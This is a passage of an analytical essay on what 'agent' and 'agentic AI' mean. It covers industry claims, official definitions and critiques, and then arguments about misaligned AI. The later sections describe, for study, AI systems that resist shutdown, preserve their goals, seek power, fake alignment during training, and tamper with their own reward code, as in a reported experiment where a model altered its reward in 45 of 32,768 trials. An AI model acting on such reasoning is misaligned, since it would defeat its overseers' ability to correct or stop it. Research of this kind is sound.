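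Adoption surveys have a similar weakness. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Some of that rise may come from managers applying the word "agent" to software they already had.

US authorities have brought cases over related claims. In April 2025 prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he said the app's AI completed online purchases by itself, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors placed the orders by hand. Users could still get what they ordered, so the alleged lie concerned who did the work. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold software that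 holds sales calls, mainly over promises about earnings and refunds. Neither case depends on a definition of "agent", so they offer little guidance on a company that accurately describes what its chatbot does but calls it an agent.

### Official definitions

The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals", which probably includes a thermostat. The same standard reserves autonomy for systems that can change their own intended use or goal without outside control. To count as autonomous, the flight program would have to be able to change the destination from Lisbon to Porto on its own. Under these definitions, a program that does what its user asked is an agent but isn't autonomous, although companies routinely advertise such programs as autonomous agents.

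The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s 2023 AI risk management framework covers AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy" but does not define agents. In January 2026 a NIST centre asked for comments on securing AI agent systems, which it described as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems.

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agentic AI the same month. Raji and Bashir quote its statement that "There is no consensus on what defines an agent". The framework instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user-defined goal. It describes agentic AI as systems that use such agents to plan across multiple steps.

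The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed existing definitions in its February 2026 paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to the abstract, the paper identifies their most common features and relates them to the OECD's own definition of an AI system. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. An AI agent perceives and acts with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a longer period with little supervision.

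This makes "agentic" narrower than "agent", whereas Schluntz and Zhang at Anthropic had made it broader by also applying it to fixed workflows. The table applies three of these vocabularies to trip-booking software.

| Software | Schluntz and Zhang | Singapore | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls in a fixed order | Agentic system, but not an agent | Probably neither, since the model plans nothing | Doubtful as an AI agent, and not agentic AI |
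| One model choosing tools in a loop | Agentic system and agent | Agentic AI | AI agent, but not agentic AI |
| Several such programs sharing out flights, hotels and meetings | Agentic system | Agentic AI | Agentic AI |

A company could accurately describe its single booking program to an engineer as "agentic", but the same description could mislead an official who had learned the word from the OECD.

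### Eleven texts and four alleged errors

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven legal, policy and industry texts with six developers' documentation and found fault with all eleven. They describe four kinds of fault: attributing human thought to software, confusing the number of agents with the nature of agency, treating autonomy as a matter of degree, and assuming that deployed systems learn and remember.

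Osmond and Jego's second criticism is the most convincing. The European Data Protection Supervisor and a report published by the European Commission both reserve "agentic AI" for systems of several agents, as the OECD does. Osmond and Jego object that a single model running in a loop can do serious damage if it has permission to change a live database, while several models that only exchange messages may do none. A regulator worried about harm should therefore ask which tools the software can use.

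They are also right that deployed models don't usually learn, so a claim such as the New South Wales government's that agents adapt "continuously through learning" can mislead. But the notes a harness saves can change what the program does next, and a user would reasonably want to know that.

Osmond and Jego's criticism of treating autonomy as a matter of degree is weaker. They argue that the change from a single answer to a loop is a difference in kind, but loops vary in how many steps they allow, how often they stop for approval and what they can alter. They themselves call some systems "highly agentic", and their proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree. The definition also mentions perceiving and planning, the sort of mental verbs they object to elsewhere.

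Some of Osmond and Jego's readings are uncharitable. The UK's data-protection regulator warned that an agentic system's purposes might be "too wide". They answer that software can't broaden its own purpose, because its prompt and tools strictly bind it. But data-protection law requires organisations to specify why they process personal data, so the warning more naturally concerns a company that states its purposes too loosely. They also object to a proposal for AI that would check its actions against treaties, on the grounds that instructions to a model are no structural constraint. If so, a prompt can't strictly bind a flight program either, contrary to their answer to the regulator.

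Osmond and Jego's choice of texts also exaggerates the failure. Several of the eleven, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework, offer only a general definition of an AI system, yet Osmond and Jego criticise them for not defining agentic AI. The eleven also include a private bank's press release and an academic working paper. Singapore is judged by a 2020 framework, although its framework for agentic AI had come out two months before their article.

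### Old research under a new name

Botti, a multi-agent systems researcher in Valencia, thinks most of the new vocabulary is unnecessary. He argues that companies use "agentic AI" for what his field calls intelligent agents, and "multiagentic" AI for what it calls multi-agent systems. He takes an example from IBM, which describes agentic AI as a framework and AI agents as its building blocks. In IBM's scenario, a smart home saves energy by coordinating separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Distributed AI researchers had studied such arrangements for decades.

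Botti also worries that developers who look only for work on "agentic AI" may miss older research on coordination, negotiation and trust, and then repeat its mistakes. Programmers have already seen groups of language models get stuck asking one another questions. He says dozens of incompatible toolkits are appearing, as they did in the 1990s before agent researchers agreed on standards. He welcomes Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside systems, as a step towards new standards.

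He doesn't deny that language models changed what agents can do. A BDI program could follow only the plans in its library, while a language model can break down an instruction that nobody anticipated. But he asks whether the new systems are more than a BDI cycle with a language model making some of the decisions.

The comparison holds in part, because a tool-using model's context serves some of the functions of beliefs and its prompt supplies a goal. But a basic loop has nothing quite like a BDI intention, because it keeps no separate record of a commitment that rules out other options. After the flight program chooses the connection through Madrid, only its own earlier text holds it to that choice. Research on when an agent should reconsider its plans therefore applies directly, which supports Botti's case for reading it. Some older work on formal vocabularies for communication between agents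 is less useful now, because two language models can discuss a fare in ordinary English.

Botti wants people to just say "agent" and "multi-agent system". Those terms work for IBM's smart home, but not for Ng, who wanted to discuss software that is somewhat like an agent without deciding whether it is one.

### Bent's redefinition

Bent wants to keep the word but define it more precisely. At a single AI conference, one paper used "agents" for language models that make medical decisions in a hierarchy, and another used the word for learners trained to play hide and seek. Bent argues that this inconsistency makes research hard to compare, because each benchmark for agents tests whatever its designers assume an agent is.

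To count as an agent under Bent's proposal, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning over several steps, and keep an internal record of the state of its environment. Bent then rates qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. An ordinary robot vacuum that maps rooms and returns to its charger is an agent with intermediate coherence and autonomy. It reaches only the threshold level for interaction with the environment and complexity of goals, and learning is its weakest dimension.

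Bent anticipates the objections that a stricter definition might discourage unusual research, oversimplify complicated systems or prove impossible to enforce, and replies that researchers can adopt the framework voluntarily and add dimensions later. A more serious problem is that Bent applies the framework's conditions inconsistently. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they don't learn, but learning is not one of the three conditions, and the robot vacuum qualifies without it. Language models with tools, the systems that revived the argument, remain an "edge case" that depends on how they are built.

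It is unclear whether the flight program meets the requirement that a system's record persist between interactions. The program normally keeps its record for only one run, so it passes if an "interaction" is one tool call but not if it is one trip. Bent also recommends that researchers specify which abilities they are testing and to what level. That would avoid this problem and tell readers more than a decision about whether the system counts as an "agent".

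### Glosslighting

LaCroix and colleagues object on moral grounds. They coined *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a redefined technical term that evokes a familiar, more impressive meaning while letting the speaker fall back on the technical one. Ordinary words often have several related meanings, which is harmless. They argue that such ambiguity becomes a problem when it misleads some audiences and the speaker can deny having meant what those audiences understood.

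LaCroix and colleagues write that an agent, in everyday speech, can deliberate, form intentions and sometimes bear moral responsibility. They think an "agentic" product is only the familiar tool loop. They quote Google's description, which includes reasoning, planning and autonomy, and argue that such language encourages headlines like "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" Another example is a report from MIT and the Boston Consulting Group, covered by TRT World, in which agentic systems behave like "autonomous teammates". LaCroix and colleagues fear that customers who think of software as a colleague may blame it for failures that its designers caused.

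*New York Times* columnist Nitsuh Abebe made a simpler version of the point in 2026. In a passage reproduced in Language Hat's *Abebe On Language*, he observed that "agent" means both an actor and a representative, which is "incredibly handy for the tech industry". A company can seem to promise an assistant while boasting that its product works well on its own. Kaur describes early users who found they had hired "a sort of bossy servant", including some whose agents deleted photo archives.

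LaCroix and colleagues count the practice as glosslighting if its misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive. This standard is reasonable for assigning responsibility, since a company can learn how customers understand its advertisements, but it also makes it easy to accuse someone of glosslighting. In a footnote, they accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history and object to the drift between its technical and everyday uses.

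Their account also requires companies to fall back on a narrow definition of "agent" when challenged. They show Google using expansive language, but they don't show it doing this. OpenAI's two definitions of March 2025 come closer, since it defined agents for the public by what they accomplish independently and for programmers as models with instructions and tools. The company published both openly, though, so the difference may reflect poor coordination between departments. The ambiguity can mislead people either way, but the claim that companies use it for deniability still needs evidence.

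They recommend plainer language, even when it is less appealing. A customer using a flight-booking program would learn more from "searches these sites and can charge up to €150 without asking" than from "agentic". Replacing the word everywhere would be harder, because "software that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its output" is accurate but leaves out whom the software acts for.

### The case for a loose word

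Milind Tambe of Harvard, who has worked on multi-agent systems since the 1990s, told TRT World that researchers then agreed that some software seemed more like an agent than other software, but could not draw a perfect line. They still found the word useful because it let people working on robots, assistants and simulations compare their work before anyone knew which differences would matter. Ng's adjective "agentic" was useful in a similar way in 2024, when developers were trying out many combinations of fixed steps and free choice.

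At first, readers could also take "agentic" as a sign that the writer was technical. Ng wrote in June 2024 that he was more likely to read an article about "agentic" workflows because technical people used the term and marketers mostly didn't. By March 2025, he was complaining to the news site TechCrunch that marketers and a few big companies had taken over the term.

Engineers, however, have moved closer to a shared definition. Bent contrasts Schluntz and Zhang's definition with one from LangChain, in which a model decides "the control flow of an application". The two overlap heavily and differ mainly on simple routers, in which a model makes one choice between prepared paths. Schluntz and Zhang class these as workflows, and Willison's definition of a model running tools in a loop would exclude most of them too. Osmond and Jego likewise found enough agreement among six developers to draft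 a common, though flawed, definition. Programmers who disagree about a particular product can now usually settle the matter by checking its code to see whether the model or the programmer chooses the next step.

Customers and officials seldom see a product's code, so they have to judge whether it is agentic from its advertising and perhaps the OECD's definition. That definition doesn't count a single model running in a loop as agentic AI.

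## Which meaning do arguments about misaligned AI rely on?

AI safety researchers call a system *misaligned* if it pursues outcomes that conflict with what people want, without anyone intending it to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Unlike misuse, misalignment requires a system that can pursue outcomes. The researchers who first described the danger in detail were thinking of the economist's rational agent.

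### The chess robot

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference in Memphis that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009, a transcript he approved). His argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He began with a system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it.

Omohundro expected a capable AI system to end up behaving like a rational agent in economics. A robot built to win chess games, for example, has a reason to rewrite its own software, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. A careless rewrite could change its goals, so it also has a reason to work out exactly what they are first. If its owner also wants it to play draughts, it must weigh one game against the other. Omohundro thought a capable system would do this by giving itself an explicit utility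 function, and that it would remove inconsistencies in its preferences because they waste resources.

Such an agent would protect its utility function, since a chess robot whose goal changed would win fewer games. It would gather energy, matter and computing time, which help with almost any goal, and it would resist being unplugged. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro derived this resistance directly from expected utility. Suppose the robot expects to win 600 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it, and it puts the chance of unplugging at 10%. The threat reduces its expected wins by 60. The robot should therefore take any precaution that removes the threat and sacrifices fewer than 60 expected wins, even if it doesn't fear death or value survival for its own sake.

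In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. He also proposed the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom thought misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which most people do without feeling a drive to do it.

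Bostrom argued that an agent whose final goal concerns the future has a reason to stay in existence, because it can probably do more to achieve the goal if it still exists then. It has a similar reason to keep its present goals, because a future version of itself with different goals would work towards something else. He thought that software able to copy itself might put preserving its goals ahead of preserving any particular copy.

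Neither step involves a utility function, so Newell's agent, which has goals but no ranking of outcomes, would already have both reasons. But an agent can have a reason to stay switched on and a better reason to let its owner switch it off. Predicting which reason prevails requires knowing how the agent weighs its goal against everything else it cares about. Resistance is easiest to predict in an agent that maximises a single narrow score, because it cares about nothing else.

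Bostrom's argument about resources depends more on maximisation. Almost any project needs some energy and material, but he claimed that a superintelligence without rivals could have reasons to keep acquiring them indefinitely. This could be true even if its goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them, and one count leaves it 99% sure that the number is right. A second count might raise this to 99.9%. If counting uses up nothing it values and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will keep counting and acquiring resources to count with. An agent satisfied with 99% certainty would stop after the first count.

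| Step | What the system must do | Does it require expected-utility maximisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Have a reason to keep running | Foresee that it could help achieve its goal later | No |
| Have a reason to keep its goals | Foresee that different goals would lead it to act differently | No |
| Resist its owner's attempt to stop it | Value its goal more than whatever resistance would cost | Not strictly, but the prediction is much weaker without it |
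| Turn its preferences into one utility function | Remove the inconsistencies among them | This step is meant to make the system a maximiser |
| Gather some resources | Foresee a use for them | No |
| Gather resources without limit | Act on every further gain, however small | Yes |

Bostrom himself qualified the instrumental convergence thesis. He noted that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to expand easily or faces equally powerful competitors. Knowing an agent's instrumental reasons also isn't enough to predict which actions it will choose.

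Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a program can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the best policy avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. The theorem extends this reasoning to a large class of the environments used in reinforcement learning. It concerns optimal policies, so it covers systems that already maximise their reward but does not show that a trained system will do so.

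### Must a capable system be a maximiser?

Omohundro used circular preferences to argue that capable systems of any design would become maximisers. Suppose the flight program prefers the 6.15 to the 8.30, the 8.30 to the 14.00, and the 14.00 to the 6.15, and will pay €1 each time it swaps a flight for one it prefers. If it starts with the 6.15, a dealer can sell it the 14.00, then the 8.30, then the 6.15, taking back its current flight each time. After three swaps it has the 6.15 again and is €3 poorer. Economists call this a *money pump*.

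Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms rule out circular preferences. Many writers on AI risk have therefore argued that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes throw away things it values. An advanced system would not do this, they argue, so advanced systems will be maximisers. These are called *coherence arguments*. Omohundro added that competition in markets and in nature pushes agents to fix only the inconsistencies that competitors currently exploit, whereas a self-improving system could look for all its inconsistencies before they are exploited.

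The theorem itself doesn't predict any such search, as *AI prediction case study 5* pointed out in a review of Omohundro's paper. Bostrom had doubts too, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort. His version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on the coherence arguments.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, accepted that powerful systems would look like maximisers but denied that this made them dangerous. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed how to construct a utility function for any behaviour whatsoever:

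U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour scores less in total. A program that only books a seat to Oslo whenever a fare contains the digit 7 maximises this function, and so does a robot that twitches on the floor. Knowing that a system maximises *some* utility function therefore doesn't help an observer predict whether it will gather resources or resist shutdown. Benthall and Clark similarly object that the Bellman equation, which defines optimal behaviour in reinforcement learning, can be satisfied in many trivial ways.

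Such a system can maximise a utility function without containing it, as Russell and Norvig's reflex vacuum cleaner does. Shah disputed only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness. He allowed that people might build goal-directed systems because they wanted them.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's reasoning technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace described one possible connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that Shah had shown only that no behaviour is impossible for a maximiser, and that some behaviours may still be much more likely than others.

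Grace also thought the system's internal workings mattered. Her example was a bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than it had for $5. The bot could simply prefer this exact sequence of purchases. But if it actually prefers a better membership and more money, and weighs them inconsistently in different comparisons, both the bot and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency. Grace expected the changed bot to pursue memberships and money more efficiently, and thought it unlikely to develop a preference for odd sequences.

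In her reply, Grace described a pressure toward coherence whose strength is unknown. She acknowledged that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years under this pressure, and that it might not affect a system without anything like preferences.

John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) assumes that a system values only the final state of the world, so every earlier step has zero reward. Coherence then rules out some behaviour, because Shah's construction depends on rewarding each action as it happens. Wentworth agreed that without the restriction on rewards, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards.

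Because of this restriction, the argument must also assume that the system cares about results some distance away. Developers often train for this themselves. The reward in DeepSWE, for example, depended only on whether the finished code passed its tests, so a model that never produced passing code would have earned nothing. This is good evidence that training favours behaviour that gets results on the training tasks, but weaker evidence that the model will care about results years later or outside those tasks.

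The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step of the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found that none shows that non-maximisers must waste what they value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. The "Dutch book" theorems do, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Another theorem, about dominated policies, assumes that the agent can rank all its options.

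Thornley focused on this assumption, called *completeness*. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. She has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Newell's agent is in a similar position when its goals select different flights and nothing ranks them.

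One can try to build a money pump for such an agent. Suppose the flight program holds a morning ticket with a window seat and has a preferential gap between any morning flight and an afternoon one. It might swap its ticket for the afternoon flight, then swap that for a morning ticket without a window seat, which is worse than its original ticket. Thornley proposes that the agent never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the program keeps the afternoon ticket. Given some assumptions about foresight, the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences and protects it from every money pump of this kind.

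The rule shows that an advanced system could remain a non-maximiser without losing anything, but not that it would. Thornley has since proposed training systems to have preferential gaps between shutdowns at different times, so that they would not prefer to delay shutdown if doing so meant giving something up. If that works, incomplete preferences would be a safety feature. The coherence argument fails as a general proof that intelligence produces maximisers, but Bostrom's more modest argument still applies to any system that plans for distant outcomes, whether or not its preferences are perfectly consistent.

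### Tools, agents and services

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky's critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that engineers could try not to build a maximiser if one would be dangerous. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted an *agent* with a *tool*. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool presents the calculation to a person in a form she can understand, along with alternatives and likely consequences.

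Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Similarly, a program that lists flights would be a tool, but it would be an agent if it also booked one. Karnofsky remarked that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps' actions, as to any set of actions. Shah built an argument on the same point six years later.

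"Agent" here mainly means something that acts without waiting for approval, the distinction Maes and Shneiderman debated in 1997. An agent doesn't need a goal that a tool lacks, since both perform the same calculation. By this definition, a booking program is easy to classify, but approval protects people only if they can judge what they are approving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that a tool would still have to work out which consequences of a complicated plan its user would want to hear about, and that this was a large part of the original problem.

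In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen doubted that tools would last. He argued that agents would beat them commercially because a tool has to wait for a person. For example, a traveller who approves each booking will lose some seats while she decides. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a program that chooses which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop can learn more from the same effort than one that processes whatever it is given.

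Branwen took his definition of "agent" from reinforcement learning, and he also counted choices made inside a computation as actions. His commercial prediction has held up well, since companies added search and payment tools to language models as soon as the models could use them reliably. But a product that books flights without asking need not have the lasting, large-scale goals that worried Bostrom. Economic pressure is a better explanation of why people remove the approval step than of where such goals would come from.

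K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One service could develop better AI, so that progress would speed up without any single system improving itself. Together, the services could perform nearly every task that a superintelligent agent could.

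Drexler objected to the assumption that a very capable system must be a single rational agent with one utility function. A company that sells flight bookings, hotel bookings and expense reports doesn't become an agent with a final goal because a traveller uses all of them. Drexler did allow some services to act as agents, provided their tasks had limits on time and resources. Grace cites him as having made an argument related to Shah's. Drexler's case is weaker for tasks that are hard to divide. Someone who wants her business run for a year wants one system that remembers its aims and coordinates the services, and companies have an incentive to sell her one.

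### Is reward what the system is after?

Reinforcement learning seemed to make it easier to identify a machine's goal, because the goal might just be reward. Omohundro had already considered a chess robot that kept count of the games it won in an internal register. If its utility function were "make this register as big as possible", the robot would stop playing and increase the register directly. He thought designers could avoid this by defining utility in terms of actual games.

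Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that the remedy is much harder when the agent has to learn what its reward depends on. They imagined a box that accurately displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward equals the number on the box, and that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

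Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left, one of which it must give up to try the paper. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.4 on each of the other 999 steps, or 399.6 in total. The agent forgoes 0.6 by running the test, so the test is worthwhile if the probability of the camera hypothesis is above about 1 in 666. The vacuum cleaner made the same kind of calculation when it decided whether to check the other square.

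Once the agent has learned that it controls its reward, Cohen and colleagues expect it to secure that control. It would gain a little by making interference less likely, and a little more by using more energy on its defences. They think the result would be catastrophic if the agent were powerful enough to win a conflict with people over that energy.

Cohen and colleagues' argument takes its set-up from reinforcement learning, but its conclusion depends on the agent being rational. They state their assumptions, among them that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong built-in bias towards the box. Underlying these is the assumption that the agent chooses actions to gain future reward. This is true by definition of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, but whether it is true of trained neural networks is an empirical question.

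Turner questioned that assumption in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He described reward as changing a network during training by strengthening the computations that came just before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it doesn't automatically acquire a reason to seize the button. It might still choose actions by their effect on rubbish.

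By the same reasoning, a designer can't assume that rewarding the robot for tidiness made it value tidiness. On Turner's argument, training with reward guarantees neither that a system will pursue reward nor that its goals will be good. The system could still come to pursue reward if training happened to strengthen thoughts about reward.

Language models can do something similar. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. It altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, despite never having had the chance to do so in training. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. The result supports Cohen and colleagues' claim that tampering is possible and Turner's claim that it depends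 on what training has strengthened. But the model tampered in only about one trial in 700, even after a curriculum designed to encourage cheating, which falls far short of the steady pursuit of reward that the 2022 argument predicts.

### Goals that training might produce

Turner's question about what training produces had already changed many researchers' arguments. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the training process, which searches for a network that scores well, from the network it finds. That network might itself search for plans that score well by its own standard. They called such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and warned that its standard could differ from the one used in training.

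Suppose the cheapest acceptable flight in every practice booking leaves in the morning. A network that looks for cheap flights and one that looks for early flights would earn the same rewards. They would choose differently only when the cheapest acceptable flight leaves in the afternoon. Hubinger and colleagues also described *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with a different goal detects that it is in training and behaves as its designers wish so that they won't modify it. This reasoning combines Bostrom's point about preserving goals with the idea of a network that can model its own training.

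Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that contains an explicit representation of its objective and searches for options that score well by it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Shah's construction can't satisfy this definition, since a utility function invented by an observer isn't inside the machine. The definition matches an older meaning of "agent", Russell and Norvig's goal-based or utility-based agent, except that the goal comes from training rather than from a programmer.

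Experiments have confirmed part of the worry. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. It had learned something other than what its designers had rewarded. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it was searching for ways to reach the end or had simply learned to run right. The experiment is therefore better evidence for wrong goals in a loose sense than for mesa-optimizers.

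Richard Ngo, who was then a researcher at DeepMind, made agency itself the thing to explain in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He doubted that the coherence arguments showed advanced systems would be agents, and broke agency down into six traits that systems could have to different degrees:

- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
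- *Planning*: it considers many possible sequences of actions.
- *Consequentialism*: it judges these plans by the outcomes they would produce.
- *Scale*: it cares about effects over large distances and long periods.
- *Coherence*: it works towards one goal without internal conflict.
- *Flexibility*: it can adapt its plans when circumstances change.

The flight program plans a little and adapts when a seat sells out, but its goal covers only one trip and it runs for a few minutes, so it has hardly any scale. A system with all six traits would be close to Bostrom's agent. Whether training will produce one depends on the tasks and rewards developers use, and Ngo expected long, open-ended tasks to make it more likely. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), he, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued that networks trained this way could learn goals that extend beyond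 their training tasks, and that instrumental convergence would then give them reasons to seek power.

In this version, Bostrom's argument still holds, but only for systems with the relevant traits, and researchers have to test for those traits instead of deriving them from intelligence. Textbooks reflect this change too. Russell and Norvig defined AI as the study of agents. Grey and Segerie instead list agency as one of five dangerous capabilities, alongside deception, situational awareness, power-seeking and autonomous replication, so a system can apparently lack agency and still be AI.

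### The scientist and the hot mess

If agency is a capability that training adds, developers might be able to leave it out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed doing so in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They define agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. They say a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its *affordances*, meaning the actions it can take and the changes it can make.

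Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, *Scientist AI*, that would keep an agent's intelligence but drop most of an agent's other properties. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system should have no preferences about what people do with its answers. They also want to use it to supervise ordinary agents. For example, if a flight-booking program tried to send a deposit to an unfamiliar account, Scientist AI might estimate a 3% probability of serious harm. If the maximum allowed were 1%, the payment would not go through.

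Scientist AI is a stricter version of Karnofsky's tool. Karnofsky's tool still searched for the action that maximised P but did not carry it out, while Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that isn't trying to bring anything about. Scientist AI would still be an agent under the 1995 definition, since it receives data and produces output. But it is non-agentic in the sense that matters to Omohundro and Bostrom, because a system with no preference between futures has no reason to protect itself in order to reach one. The argument therefore relies on the rational-agent meaning, and Bengio and colleagues add the reinforcement learner's incentive to tamper with reward when they explain why current training is dangerous.

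The proposal has a practical difficulty, which follows from Branwen's essay. Anyone can write a short loop that uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to get a traveller to Lisbon before noon, then takes the action most likely to succeed. The predictor still has no goals, but the predictor and the loop together are an agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore need rules about who may use the system and for what. Researchers would also have to check that training for accurate prediction doesn't produce the kind of hidden goals that Hubinger and colleagues described.

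Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether capable models fail in the way that a rational agent with the wrong goal would. Such an agent should make the same kind of mistake each time, because it is consistently aiming at something else. A confused system should fail differently on each attempt. Hägele and colleagues separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

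average squared error = bias² + variance

They defined *incoherence* as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a model has to estimate a fare that is really €140. If it answers €160 every time, its average squared error is 400, all from bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it answers €120 half the time and €160 the other half, its average answer is right but its average squared error is still 400, all from variance, and its incoherence is 1.

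Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks that included science questions and programming problems. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent in some settings and less so in others. The researchers concluded that future failures might resemble industrial accidents more often than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

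Their result counts against the expectation that greater capability automatically brings coherence, and it fits Grace's view that the pressure is real but may be weak. It is less informative about Bostrom's agent, because the tasks were short, the models dated from 2025, and most of the errors probably came from the difficulty of the tasks, not from the models pursuing a different outcome. A system could also make erratic arithmetic mistakes while steadily avoiding shutdown, and an arithmetic test would detect only the mistakes.

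## Which meanings do lawyers, economists, security engineers, multi-agent researchers and ethicists rely on?

Alignment researchers worry mostly about what a system is trying to achieve. Economists and lawyers ask how far the system does what its principal wanted. Benthall and Clark call this sense "agent-for", because the purpose belongs to somebody else. A program can fail its principal without having long-term goals, so this danger doesn't depend on the kind of system Bostrom described. Security engineers, multi-agent researchers and ethicists use other meanings of "agent", and each group looks for the harm its own meaning suggests.

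### What the principal can't see

In economics, the *principal-agent problem* is hard to solve because the principal can't fully observe what the agent does. Economists developed principal-agent theory in the 1970s to explain, among other things, why managers spend shareholders' money on their own comfort. The theory requires both everyday meanings of "agent", because the agent acts for someone else and also has preferences of his own.

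Suppose a traveller hires a human travel agent. She can see the fare he finds, but not how hard he looked. A fare under €150 saves her €60. A careful search finds one 80% of the time and takes effort he values at €10, while a quick look finds one 40% of the time and takes no effort.

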